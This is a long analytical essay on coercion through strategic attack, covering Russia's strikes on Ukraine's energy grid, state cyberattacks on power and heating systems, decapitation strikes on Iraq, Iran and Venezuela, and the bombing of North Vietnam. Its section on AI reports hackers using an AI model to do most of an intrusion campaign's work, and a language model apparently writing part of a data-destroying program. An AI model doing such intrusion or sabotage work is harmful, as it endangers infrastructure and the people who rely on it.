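Breaking civilian will is probably one of Russia's aims. In August 2026 its defence ministry told Ukrainians that "in winter, you'll get a freeze", as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s defense ministry threatens to “freeze” Ukraine this winter*. In October RFE/RL's *A Russian Blueprint For A Cold, Dark Winter In Ukraine* described a document containing a plan to cut off much of civilians' power, heat and water. Russia officially says it attacks energy sites that support Ukraine's military. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four Russian commanders over the first winter's strikes, on charges that include attacking civilian objects.

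The strikes may be worthwhile to Russia even if no Ukrainian changes their mind. They force Ukraine to use scarce air-defence missiles to protect power plants, which leaves fewer to protect the army and other targets. In April 2024 Russia fired 11 missiles at the Trypilska plant near Kyiv. Zelensky said the defenders shot down seven and then ran out of interceptors, and the other four destroyed the plant.

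Russia may also want to damage Ukraine's economy. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia's objective was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". In early December, operators were limiting power to industry, and Russia had begun systematic attacks on supermarket warehouses. By Griffith's test, such attacks make more sense in Ukraine than they did in Iraq, because the war is long and Ukraine builds most of its own drones, though it also has outside help. Many of these drones are built in small workshops that can run on generators, and there is little public evidence that blackouts have seriously reduced production.

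Russia may also be trying to drive people out of Ukraine. In January 2026 the journalist Owen Matthews argued in a Spectator article, summarised in Charter 97's *British Media Declassify Putin's New Plan For Ukraine* (2026), that Russia wanted to make cities uninhabitable and send a new wave of refugees into the European Union. Kyiv's mayor estimated that 600,000 people left the city that month, and more were leaving in autumn 2026. Departures deprive Ukraine of workers and future soldiers. But they also reduce demand for electricity, and people who have gone abroad put less pressure on the government to make peace, much as leaving London relieved pressure during the Blitz.

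Finally, Russia can offer to stop its attacks. In March 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 30-day halt to attacks on energy infrastructure, but Russia and Ukraine soon accused each other of breaking it. In late January 2026 Russia paused strikes on Kyiv for a few days at President Trump's request, then resumed large attacks in early February. Russia gives up little by pausing and may please Washington, but each time a pause ends, Ukrainians have another reason to doubt a larger promise. In September 2026 Russia again rejected a Ukrainian proposal to stop fighting along the current front line.

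Ukraine has leverage too, because it can hit Russia's energy industry. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war* (2025) argued that more attacks on Russian oil refineries would protect Ukraine's grid better than anything else. A year later, Zelensky said Ukraine had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity, but Russia was attacking the grid more heavily than ever.

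## Cyberattacks on power grids and pipelines

Hackers can cut off electricity without damaging any equipment. Grid companies open and close the switches at their substations remotely, and an intruder who gets into the control system can do the same. In principle, a government could use this to threaten another country's power supply without firing a missile. There is still no publicly known case of a government winning a major political concession this way.

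### Ukraine's short blackouts

On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected about 30 substations belonging to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls to slow the recovery. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours, but the companies were still operating under constraints two months later. E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

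A group called Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, had carried out the attack. It struck again shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a substation near Kyiv. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), a study of five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, estimates that the attack cut enough power to supply up to 600,000 homes. Operators had learned from the first attack and restored power in 75 minutes. The hackers' software could in theory have caused lasting damage by disabling the devices that protect grid equipment, but the hackers had entered the wrong network addresses.

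Sandworm caused a third blackout in late 2022, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), a report for the security company Mandiant. Mandiant did not disclose how many customers lost power or for how long. The blackout coincided with the start of Russia's missile attacks on the grid, which cut off far more power than any of the cyberattacks did. The 2015 cyberattack interrupted only about 0.015 percent of one day's electricity consumption in Ukraine. Russia attached no public demand to any of the three blackouts, and Ukraine made no known concession.

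### NotPetya and the attack on Poland

In June 2017 Sandworm carried out Russia's most damaging cyberattack on Ukraine by hiding a self-copying program, NotPetya, in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software. The attack did not target the grid, but it permanently destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and, by Maschmeyer's figures, reduced the country's output that year by about 0.5 percent. Infected computers displayed a fake ransom demand, and paying it could not restore the data. NotPetya reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Ukraine continued to move towards the European Union, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence.

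On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the country's computer emergency team, found that at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators but kept generating electricity. Even if all of them had stopped, the grid would have remained stable. At a plant that heats almost half a million customers, security software stopped a program that had begun destroying data on more than 100 computers. The hackers tried a modified version later that day, and it also failed.

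The hackers did more harm at a smaller plant, which heats about 50,000 people. The attack shut down the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system at about 7 a.m., according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Staff began recovery work half an hour later, while the hackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the software, and no customer lost heat or electricity. People at the plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers for the failure.

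The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* (2026) quotes a senior minister who said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings about the wind and solar farms suggest that a grid collapse was unlikely, but losing heat in that weather would have been dangerous. The hackers did not ask for money or a change in Polish policy. Britain and the European Union responded with joint sanctions in July 2026, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

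### Why governments have not given in

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applies the usual requirements for coercion to cyberattacks. The attacker must make a clear threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh the cost of giving in. The victim must believe that the attacker will carry out the threat and that complying will end the harm.

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine did not include a clear threat, so Ukraine would not have known what to concede even if it had wanted to give in. Maschmeyer lists several guesses about what the attacks meant. Some analysts thought Russia was warning the United States and NATO, while others thought it was reminding Ukraine of its weakness or telling foreign companies to stay away.

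An attacker could solve this by claiming responsibility and stating a demand, but would then lose the protection of anonymity. Investigators can take a long time to identify attackers publicly, and they may disagree. CISA did not blame Russia for the 2015 blackout in its alert until July 2021, although Ukraine had done so within days. CERT Polska attributed the Polish attacks to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

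A cyber threat is also hard to prove in advance. A government can show off its bombers and still use them the next day, but a hacker who proves that they can switch off a substation also warns its owner, who can change the passwords, fix the fault or disconnect the system. Owners don't always act on a warning. The Ukrainian companies had discovered the intruders months before the 2015 blackout and had done nothing, but an attacker can hardly rely on that.

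The threatened harm has usually been small as well. In Pape's rule, C is the future harm a government can avoid by conceding. If Ukraine expected another attack like the one in 2015, conceding would have spared some of its people six hours without power, which is very little compared with losing territory or the right to choose its allies.

The broader record also suggests that cyberattacks rarely coerce governments. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) found that disruption, espionage and efforts to damage an opponent's systems usually fail to win political concessions. A version of its dataset covering 2000 to 2016 contains 272 major operations, of which 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption and 35 were attempts to do more serious damage. A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, used data from the same years and found that few attacks sought a decisive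 effect. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because spies don't normally demand concessions and most attackers didn't try to do much harm.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects. Intensity depends on how severe the effects are and how many systems they reach. Control is how far the hackers can direct the system they have entered and the effects they cause through it. Improving one tends to make the others worse, because all three depend on secretly exploiting systems that someone else designed. Hackers need time to learn how the equipment works, they make more mistakes when they hurry, and the more systems they enter, the more likely someone is to notice them.

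In 2014, hackers prepared an attack on Ukraine's election commission in two or three months, but they overlooked its backups, and the commission restored its systems before polling day. The hacking group Sandworm spent 31 months on its attack on Kyiv's power grid, which lasted 75 minutes. It prepared NotPetya in six months and did far more damage, but could not control where the malware spread. A follow-up, BadRabbit, took twelve months and was better controlled, but hit only about 200 targets.

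The Polish attack also fits the pattern. The hackers spent just 11 days in the smaller plant's network and caused only a brief stoppage.

Still, five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group, are a narrow basis for a general theory. Some of the evidence has simpler explanations. Sandworm's wrong addresses look like carelessness, and difficult tasks take longer in most fields. About 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sandworm controlled it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command is slow because it inherited the patient methods of an intelligence agency, and that the technology would allow faster operations.

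Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That is plausible if preparation begins only when a crisis does, but a government can prepare years ahead. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. Such access could make an attack possible at short notice, though China would have to keep the access hidden until it attacked.

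### Why criminals get paid

Criminals often win concessions with cyberattacks. On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide encrypted data at Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The hackers had reached only the company's business computers, but Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial quickly paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

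Colonial knew exactly what the gang wanted and could easily afford it. The pipeline normally carried about 2.5 million barrels a day, so the ransom came to less than two dollars per barrel of one day's flow. Paying did not threaten the company's survival or require it to give up anything irreplaceable. DarkSide also had a reason to keep its word, because future victims would be less willing to pay a gang that cheated. It could build a reputation for keeping its word under a trade name while its members stayed anonymous.

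Colonial Pipeline's ransom payment to DarkSide did not help it much, because the gang's decryption tool was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. The FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin. DarkSide said it had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and within a week it announced that it was closing under American pressure. The US government had conceded nothing. Ransom payments by companies therefore give little reason to think that larger attacks would win political concessions. A government cannot treat the loss of territory as a business expense, as a company can treat a ransom, and it has police, spies and armed forces to use against the attacker.

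### What AI changes

Much of the work behind these attacks was reconnaissance, which AI systems can do quickly and in many networks at once. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers were spying, but sabotage also begins with breaking into a network and learning its layout.

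The use of AI in the Polish attacks was less impressive. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of a data-destroying program that the hackers used against a manufacturing company the same day. The code was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file. AI models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence of what an AI-run attack could do now. Better models could avoid such mistakes and shorten the months of preparation that Maschmeyer describes, which would ease the trade-off between speed and control.

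Attacking many places at once could also make blackouts last longer, even if each substation were just as easy to restore. Suppose a region has 20 repair crews, and each needs two hours to reach a substation and switch it back on by hand. After an attack on 30 substations, the crews would finish in about four hours. After an attack on 300 they would need 30 hours, and after an attack on 3,000 they would need twelve and a half days. Recovery would take longer still if the grid no longer had manual controls or enough staff who could use them. It would also take longer if the hackers damaged large transformers, since replacements can take months to arrive.

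AI could also help hackers attack repeatedly. American bombers could return to the same German oil plant whenever it restarted, whereas a cyberattack often reveals the weakness it used, which the victim can then fix. If AI found new weaknesses faster than engineers fixed the old ones, hackers could keep a grid down for much longer. Defenders can also use AI, which Maschmeyer expected to make intruders easier to detect. In Poland, automatic detection protected the larger heating plant, although intruders had first entered its network months earlier.

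An attacker would still have to make a believable demand. One with secret access to hundreds of systems could switch off one to show that its threat against the others was real, which a hacker with access to a single substation cannot do. But the victim would then search the rest or disconnect them. If the victim gave in instead, it would have no good way to check that the attacker had left every network, and checking would be harder the more networks an AI had entered.

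## Killing leaders and striking the centre of government

Decapitation targets a society's leaders directly, whereas bombing, blockade and blackouts hurt the whole society to make its leaders give in. Its advocates have hoped for a faster victory with fewer deaths. The United States tried it against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its high command in a single morning. More than nine months later, the Iranian government was still in power and refusing the main US and Israeli demands.

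### Warden's five rings

John Warden, the US Air Force colonel who did most to promote decapitation, pictured an enemy country as five concentric rings. The leadership is at the centre, surrounded in turn by system essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as railways and bridges, the population, and the armed forces in the field. An army has to fight through the outer ring to threaten the centre, but aircraft can fly over it. Warden wanted aircraft to attack the leadership because only leaders can make concessions. If bombers couldn't find the leaders, hitting the other inner rings might still put pressure on them or leave them unable to act.

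Warden set out the theory in *The Enemy as a System* (1995), which War on the Rocks describes as a refinement of the thinking behind the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. It treats a country's performance in war as a product:

physical strength × morale = outcome

Warden thought morale was too hard to predict, whereas bombers could reliably destroy physical things. His formula multiplies physical strength by morale to give the outcome, so cutting physical strength to a tenth cuts the outcome to a tenth, however determined the enemy remains. Unlike Douhet's theory, his doesn't depend on panic. But the formula describes how well a country can fight, and doesn't explain why its leaders would concede.

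The method was to strike many targets at once, which *Out of the Web and into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) calls parallel warfare. Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets. Suppose it has 300 and needs 30 days to repair each one. An attacker who hits two a day will never have more than 60 out of action, and the defenders can move guns and repair crews where they are needed. An attacker who hits 200 on the first night puts two-thirds out of action before the defenders can respond. Warden expected this to paralyse the state, so that its parts could no longer work together even if much of it survived.

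### Instant Thunder and the hunt for Saddam Hussein

Within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Warden's staff in the Pentagon wrote a plan called Instant Thunder. They chose the name to contrast with Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam. The plan called for about six days of attacks on 84 targets, including government offices, telephone exchanges, power stations and oil refineries. Warden expected the attacks to isolate Saddam Hussein and either force Iraq out of Kuwait or lead to his overthrow. The plan largely ignored the Iraqi army in Kuwait, which General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, wanted to destroy. General Charles Horner, who would command the air war, sent Warden home but kept some of his officers and built on his target list.

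The 1991 bombing of Iraq lasted 43 days, and the coalition aimed fewer than 1 percent of its air strikes at leadership targets. Those strikes wrecked ministries and telephone exchanges, and power cuts caused further disruption. But Saddam Hussein spent much of the war in ordinary houses, and his orders still reached the army. After almost two weeks of bombing, Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi town of Khafji. Missile crews kept firing at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war, and in late February the army obeyed an order to leave Kuwait.

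Warden's supporters could reply that there were too few strikes for a fair test. One reason there were so few is that on 13 February American bombs hit a Baghdad bunker that planners had taken for a command post, killing several hundred civilians sheltering there. Washington then sharply restricted attacks on the capital. But the Khafji attack came before those restrictions, when paralysis should have been greatest.

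Two days before the coalition's ground attack, Iraq agreed to leave Kuwait under a Soviet plan, but Washington rejected the terms. Pape credits this concession to the bombing of the Iraqi army, which was losing its ability to hold Kuwait, rather than to the strikes on Baghdad. This explanation fits the rest of his theory and the coalition's targeting, since most of its bombs fell on the army.

The United States made killing Saddam a more explicit aim in 2003. On the opening night of the invasion, two stealth aircraft and about 40 cruise missiles hit a farm near Baghdad where American intelligence wrongly thought he was staying. On 7 April a bomber dropped four large bombs on a Baghdad neighbourhood, missed him again and killed 18 civilians. Human Rights Watch counted 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its intended target. Many relied on satellite phone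 signals, which could locate a phone only to within about 100 metres.

Ground troops took Baghdad two days after the second attempt to kill Saddam and captured him in December. Talmadge notes in *After the strike* that the attempt at a quick victory overthrew him but left a chaotic country that tied down American forces for more than five years. The occupation authorities had dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, so no commander could order its former soldiers to stop fighting.

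### Successors and the authority to surrender

Better intelligence has since made leaders easier to find, but states and armed groups can still replace them. In April 1996 a Russian missile killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the president of Chechnya, which was fighting for independence. His vice-president took over, and in August Chechen fighters recaptured the capital and Russia agreed to withdraw. Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in 1992. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, led it for 32 years and made it far stronger.

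Nasrallah's own death is better evidence that killing leaders can work. Israel killed him in September 2024, along with many senior commanders, and two months later Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire, dropping its demand that Israel stop fighting in Gaza first. But Israel had also destroyed many of Hezbollah's rockets and invaded southern Lebanon, so the killings were not the only cause. Hezbollah began firing at Israel again in March 2026, in retaliation for the killing of Khamenei.

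A successor may also be less willing to compromise. Escalation Trap's *The Illusion of Control* argues that foreign attacks weaken moderates, strengthen the security services and turn loyalty to a ruler into loyalty to the country. A dead leader can become a symbol. According to 19FortyFive, Russia tried to kill President Zelensky early in its invasion of Ukraine, then decided that he would be more dangerous as a martyr. This account is hard to verify, and good protection would explain his survival equally well.

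Even a successor who wants to concede needs enough authority to make others obey. Japan's surrender in 1945 depended on a chain of command that still worked. The successor must also believe that conceding is safer than fighting on. Suppose a new leader sees a 60 percent chance of surviving if the war goes on. Conceding is safer only if the leader thinks the attacker is more than 60 percent likely to spare them afterwards. Killing the previous leader makes fighting on look more dangerous, but it may also make the attacker's promises less believable, in which case the successor may still prefer to fight.

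### The air war on Iran

The strikes of 28 February 2026 came during talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Israeli aircraft hit the compound in Tehran where Ali Khamenei, supreme leader for 36 years, and other senior officials were meeting. The day's strikes killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. By early April the dead included about 50 senior officials, among them the intelligence minister and Ali Larijani, who headed the national security council.

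The attackers also tried to disable the state around these leaders. Cyberattacks helped cut internet traffic to as little as 1 percent of normal for more than 60 hours, and hackers used a popular prayer app to urge soldiers to lay down their weapons. Aircraft bombed the headquarters of the police and of the Basij, the militia the government uses against protesters. Jackson (2026) recalls in *An Unlearned Lesson* that President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government".

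Iran fired its first missiles at Israel and the Gulf states within about three hours of the opening attack. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, attribute this to a "mosaic defence" that the Revolutionary Guards adopted in 2005, which gave local commanders authority to keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. An interim council took charge on 1 March, and on 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader, although he had been wounded in the war. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, called the opening attack one of the most effective decapitation strikes in history. It said the attack might have caused temporary paralysis but had brought neither collapse nor victory.

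No uprising followed. The security forces had killed thousands of protesters only weeks earlier, and the government's opponents had no army that could take advantage of the bombing. Talmadge points out that in Afghanistan in 2001, by contrast, American aircraft worked with special forces and an Afghan resistance movement. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Air Campaign as Regime Change* (2026) argues that air strikes can destroy leaders and government buildings but can't control what happens on the ground afterwards.

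On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender. A month later he threatened to destroy Iran's power stations and bridges if it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and on 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Within hours the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and Iran agreed to reopen the strait as part of it. Iran's agreement may be the clearest concession that either side's threats produced during the war, but it was partial and brief. Trump had dropped his demand for surrender and accepted Iran's ten-point proposal as a basis for talks. Iran soon stopped traffic through the strait again, citing Israeli attacks on Lebanon.

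The talks failed within days, and the United States began its blockade. The memorandum signed on 17 June gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Fighting resumed on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. By some accounts, hardliners had launched those attacks in defiance of Iran's leaders. If so, the mosaic defence had a serious drawback, because commanders who could fight without orders could also ignore an order to stop. Killing more leaders would probably make such a force harder to restrain.

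Neither side returned to fighting on the scale of March. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on 9 November that Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major escalation. By early December that hope had faded. American forces had turned back 163 ships, and Iran was claiming that its mines had hit more tankers (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (PBS News, 2026) described a war with no end in sight.

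### What the bombing of Iran achieved

The campaign achieved a great deal through brute force, sinking or crippling much of Iran's navy and damaging its air defences, missile sites, nuclear facilities and command posts. Estimates of the number killed in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650. The dead included about 120 children killed at a school in Minab on the first day.

The aims that depended on Iranian decisions went largely unmet. Iran's government survived, and according to Jackson it had made no major concessions on its nuclear programme by mid-July. In late October it rejected a peace plan from Qatar and said its nuclear policy would not change. Its allies in Lebanon and Yemen were still fighting, and in November Iran was still firing drones and missiles at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. Even a full reopening of the strait would only have restored the access that existed before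 the war.

Bombing could not destroy Iran's enriched uranium as it had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, because much of the uranium was deep underground. In April Trump said the United States would work with Iran to dig it up and remove it. Without Iran's cooperation, the United States would probably have to send in troops to do that.

There is also some evidence that the new leaders are less restrained. In November the Revolutionary Guards abandoned Iran's self-imposed 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, although foreign governments disagreed about how much it constrained Iran. But Khamenei had also rejected American demands and overseen the killing of protesters, so his successors may be responding to nine months of war as much as to his death.

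Mohsen Rezaei, who eventually replaced Larijani at the national security council, had led the Revolutionary Guards in 1988, when his gloomy assessment helped persuade Khomeini to accept a ceasefire with Iraq. But in autumn 2026 Rezaei rejected an American counterproposal and repeated Iran's own demands. This time no foreign army was advancing on Iran's territory, and its forces could still threaten shipping despite the bombing. In Pape's terms, the attackers had increased the harm Iran suffered for resisting without removing its hope that resistance would work.

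Critics disagree about how badly the campaign failed. Jackson compares it with five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East and argues that American and Israeli leaders again mistook military superiority for the ability to achieve a political result. The comparison is useful but loose, since three of the five attempts involved full ground invasions, and Jackson accepts that the 1953 coup in Iran, which installed a friendly government that lasted 25 years, was arguably a success. Shuker and Milburn went further than Jackson, writing on 14 July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That judgement now looks weak, since Washington renewed its blockade the same day.

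The campaign's defenders put more weight on the damage done and the threat of further attacks. Trump wrote on 3 December that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" without using major force and could end the war quickly. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a threat to do more carries less weight now that Iran has survived so much over nine months. CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* makes the more modest general case that air power alone can achieve "stunning results" if governments choose suitable objectives. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) summarises a review by the law professor Michael Schmitt, who found that air power was unlikely to win a war alone but could do much to prepare the way for other methods. These arguments support bombing Iran to weaken its forces much more than they support the hope that killing its leaders would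 produce an obedient government.

### The seizure of Venezuela's president

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States removed another leader and obtained far more from his successor. In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American aircraft struck air defences and other sites around Caracas while helicopters carried special forces to President Nicolás Maduro's compound. The troops seized Maduro and his wife, and the United States flew them to New York to face drug charges. The bombing lasted only long enough to protect the raid, but the United States had been building up forces nearby for months and had begun seizing tankers carrying Venezuelan oil.

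Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She first demanded his return, then offered to cooperate with Washington. Over the following weeks her government agreed to let the United States control sales of Venezuelan oil, starting with 30 to 50 million barrels. It also released hundreds of political prisoners and changed the law to give private and foreign companies a larger role in the oil industry. These were large concessions, especially from a movement that had made state control of oil one of its main causes.

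Trump threatened Rodríguez with a worse fate than Maduro's if she refused to cooperate, but he did not demand that her government give up power. He passed over the main opposition leader, María Corina Machado, and most of Maduro's officials kept their jobs. Rodríguez could therefore comply and remain president, with an army and civil service that still followed orders. Venezuela also had nothing like the Strait of Hormuz that it could use to retaliate against the United States.

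Rodríguez may not have needed much persuading. The press reported that people close to her had told American officials before the raid that they would work with Washington once Maduro was gone. If so, the raid succeeded partly by bringing to power someone who already cared less about the disputed issues. In Iran, by contrast, the attackers killed dozens of senior officials while urging the public to overthrow the rest, so a successor who wanted to bargain had much less reason to think that conceding would be safe.

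## North Vietnam: two bombing campaigns and the suppliers behind the country

The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 without making it give up its war in South Vietnam. It bombed the North heavily again in 1972, and the two governments signed a peace agreement the following January. By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting a different kind of war and Washington was asking for much less, so the contrast does not prove that bombing works if it is heavy enough, as supporters of air power have often argued. In both campaigns, most of North Vietnam's weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories American bombers could not attack.

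### Rolling Thunder

A peace settlement in 1954 had split Vietnam into a communist North and a South that the United States came to support. The North sent men and supplies to the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas fighting the Southern government. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against the North. His officials told the public that the aim was to reduce this flow. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations staff study based on the Pentagon's secret history of the war, reports that in private they also hoped to raise morale in the South and break the will of the North's leaders. The officials reasoned that the North was poor and had made great sacrifices to build its few factories, so its leaders would rather postpone conquering the South than lose them.

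Johnson also wanted to keep China out of the war, since hundreds of thousands of Chinese troops had fought the Americans in Korea. He approved targets gradually, kept bombers away from the Chinese border and most of Hanoi and Haiphong, the main port, and refused to mine the harbours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had wanted to hit 94 targets quickly. According to the foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), the official history of the first two years, the Air Force had never operated with so many restraints and so little effect.

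North Vietnam had little industry to threaten. Modern industry produced only about 12 percent of the country's output, and at first the Joint Chiefs found just eight industrial sites worth listing. Oil seemed a better target because the country imported all its fuel and kept 97 percent of its storage capacity at 13 sites. American aircraft began attacking the main depots on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70 percent of the bulk storage within a month. But tankers unloaded onto barges offshore, more fuel arrived in drums, and the North Vietnamese scattered the drums along roads and in villages and rice paddies. The Pentagon's historians found no evidence that the country had ever run seriously short of fuel.

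By October 1968 Rolling Thunder had destroyed 65 percent of the North's oil storage, 59 percent of its power plants and 55 percent of its major bridges. Clodfelter (1987), in *Air Power and Limited War*, puts the weight of bombs at 600,000 tons, although Pentagon spokesmen had announced 864,000 tons by December 1967. American aircraft dropped more than three times Clodfelter's figure on South Vietnam. Researchers quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011) linked heavier bombing there to greater Viet Cong control. In 1966 the United States spent $9.60 for every dollar of damage it did in the North, and it lost more than 900 aircraft over the whole campaign.

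An American government review in 1969 estimated that the bombing had killed about 52,000 civilians in the North. The CIA's *An Assessment of the Rolling Thunder Program Through December 1967* (1968) counted 48,000 civilians killed or wounded by the end of 1967, so the death toll may have been much lower. Even 52,000 deaths would be about one for every 12 tons of bombs, whereas German bombs killed almost one British civilian per ton. American pilots mostly aimed at roads, railways and bridges, and the North Vietnamese had dug shelters and moved many people out of the cities.

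### Why supplies kept reaching the South

In December 1967 Jason, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, reported that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, a volume of the Department of Defense's secret history of the war, Jason found that the flow of men and supplies to the South had greatly increased since the bombing began. The group examined nine other strategies, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes, but could not devise a bombing campaign that would reduce the number of men going south.

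Clodfelter reports that communist battalions in the South fought on average one day in 30 and together needed only 34 tons of outside supplies a day. North Vietnam was importing about 5,700 tons a day. American estimates of the share of supplies that bombing destroyed in Laos, on the main route south, ran from 20 to 35 percent. If the true figure was 35 percent, the North had to send 52 tons a day to deliver 34, which was less than 1 percent of its imports. A CIA paper that assumed a larger force and heavier fighting estimated that the force needed 165 tons a day, or about 3 percent of imports.

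The bombing made transport easier in one way: it shut down most of the North's modern industry, so the coal and raw materials for that industry no longer had to be carried. Freight traffic fell by about a fifth in 1967. The CIA concluded that the transport system had more capacity to move supplies than at any time since the bombing began, and that supplies were moving south at record levels. Pentagon analysts estimated that the destruction of factories had also freed 33,000 workers, who could repair roads and bridges. The government needed about 750,000 extra workers and soldiers over three years, and population growth alone supplied 720,000.

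The military commanders rejected these conclusions. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, pointed out that attacks on roads and railways had left Haiphong able to move only 2,700 tons a day inland, while 4,400 tons were arriving by ship. The staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a report that damage statistics did not reflect the erosion of communist stockpiles or the disruption of life in the North. These were reasonable objections, but even 2,700 tons a day was about 80 times what the forces in the South needed from outside. On 30 and 31 January 1968 those forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive, so any erosion of their stockpiles was limited.

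The Joint Chiefs blamed Johnson's restrictions, and they were partly right. The slow start gave North Vietnam time to disperse its fuel and build a strong air defence with Soviet missiles. But by the end of October 1967, American aircraft had hit all but five of the 57 targets the chiefs had recommended that August. Haiphong's port was the main exception, and the CIA doubted that even mining it would cut off essential supplies. The restrictions therefore explain Rolling Thunder's high cost better than they explain the continued flow of supplies to the South.

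Jason also found no sign that the bombing had weakened the leaders' determination, and said that attacks on a society tend to strengthen popular support for its government. The CIA similarly reported that North Vietnamese had tolerated hardship better under daily bombing than after it stopped. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on supplies. It came largely from Hanoi's own broadcasts and newspapers, and the Survey's interviews with Germans had found almost no sign that bombing stiffened resistance. But the leaders kept sending men south, which fits Jason's finding about them.

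Rolling Thunder may have won one small concession, Hanoi's agreement to hold talks, which committed North Vietnam to very little. Hanoi agreed after Johnson stopped bombing most of the North in March 1968, and American agencies later judged that its wish to end the raids had probably played some role.

### The 1972 campaigns

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with most of its regular army, including many tanks and heavy guns. Most American troops had left by then. President Richard Nixon had just visited Beijing and was about to visit Moscow, and he judged that neither government would risk these new relations for Hanoi's sake.

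Nixon closed the port of Haiphong with mines. On 9 May, aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* dropped 36 mines into its approach channel, set to activate three days later so that foreign ships could leave. The Navy later laid thousands more along the coast. According to Clodfelter, North Vietnam's imports by sea fell from more than 250,000 tons a month to almost nothing.

The bombing campaign later called Linebacker I began the next day. Nixon at first banned raids close to China, Hanoi and Haiphong, but soon relaxed these limits and let commanders choose most of the targets. The commanders also had much more accurate weapons. On 13 May laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of attacks during Rolling Thunder. Imports by land fell from 160,000 tons a month to 30,000, and total imports fell by more than 90 percent.

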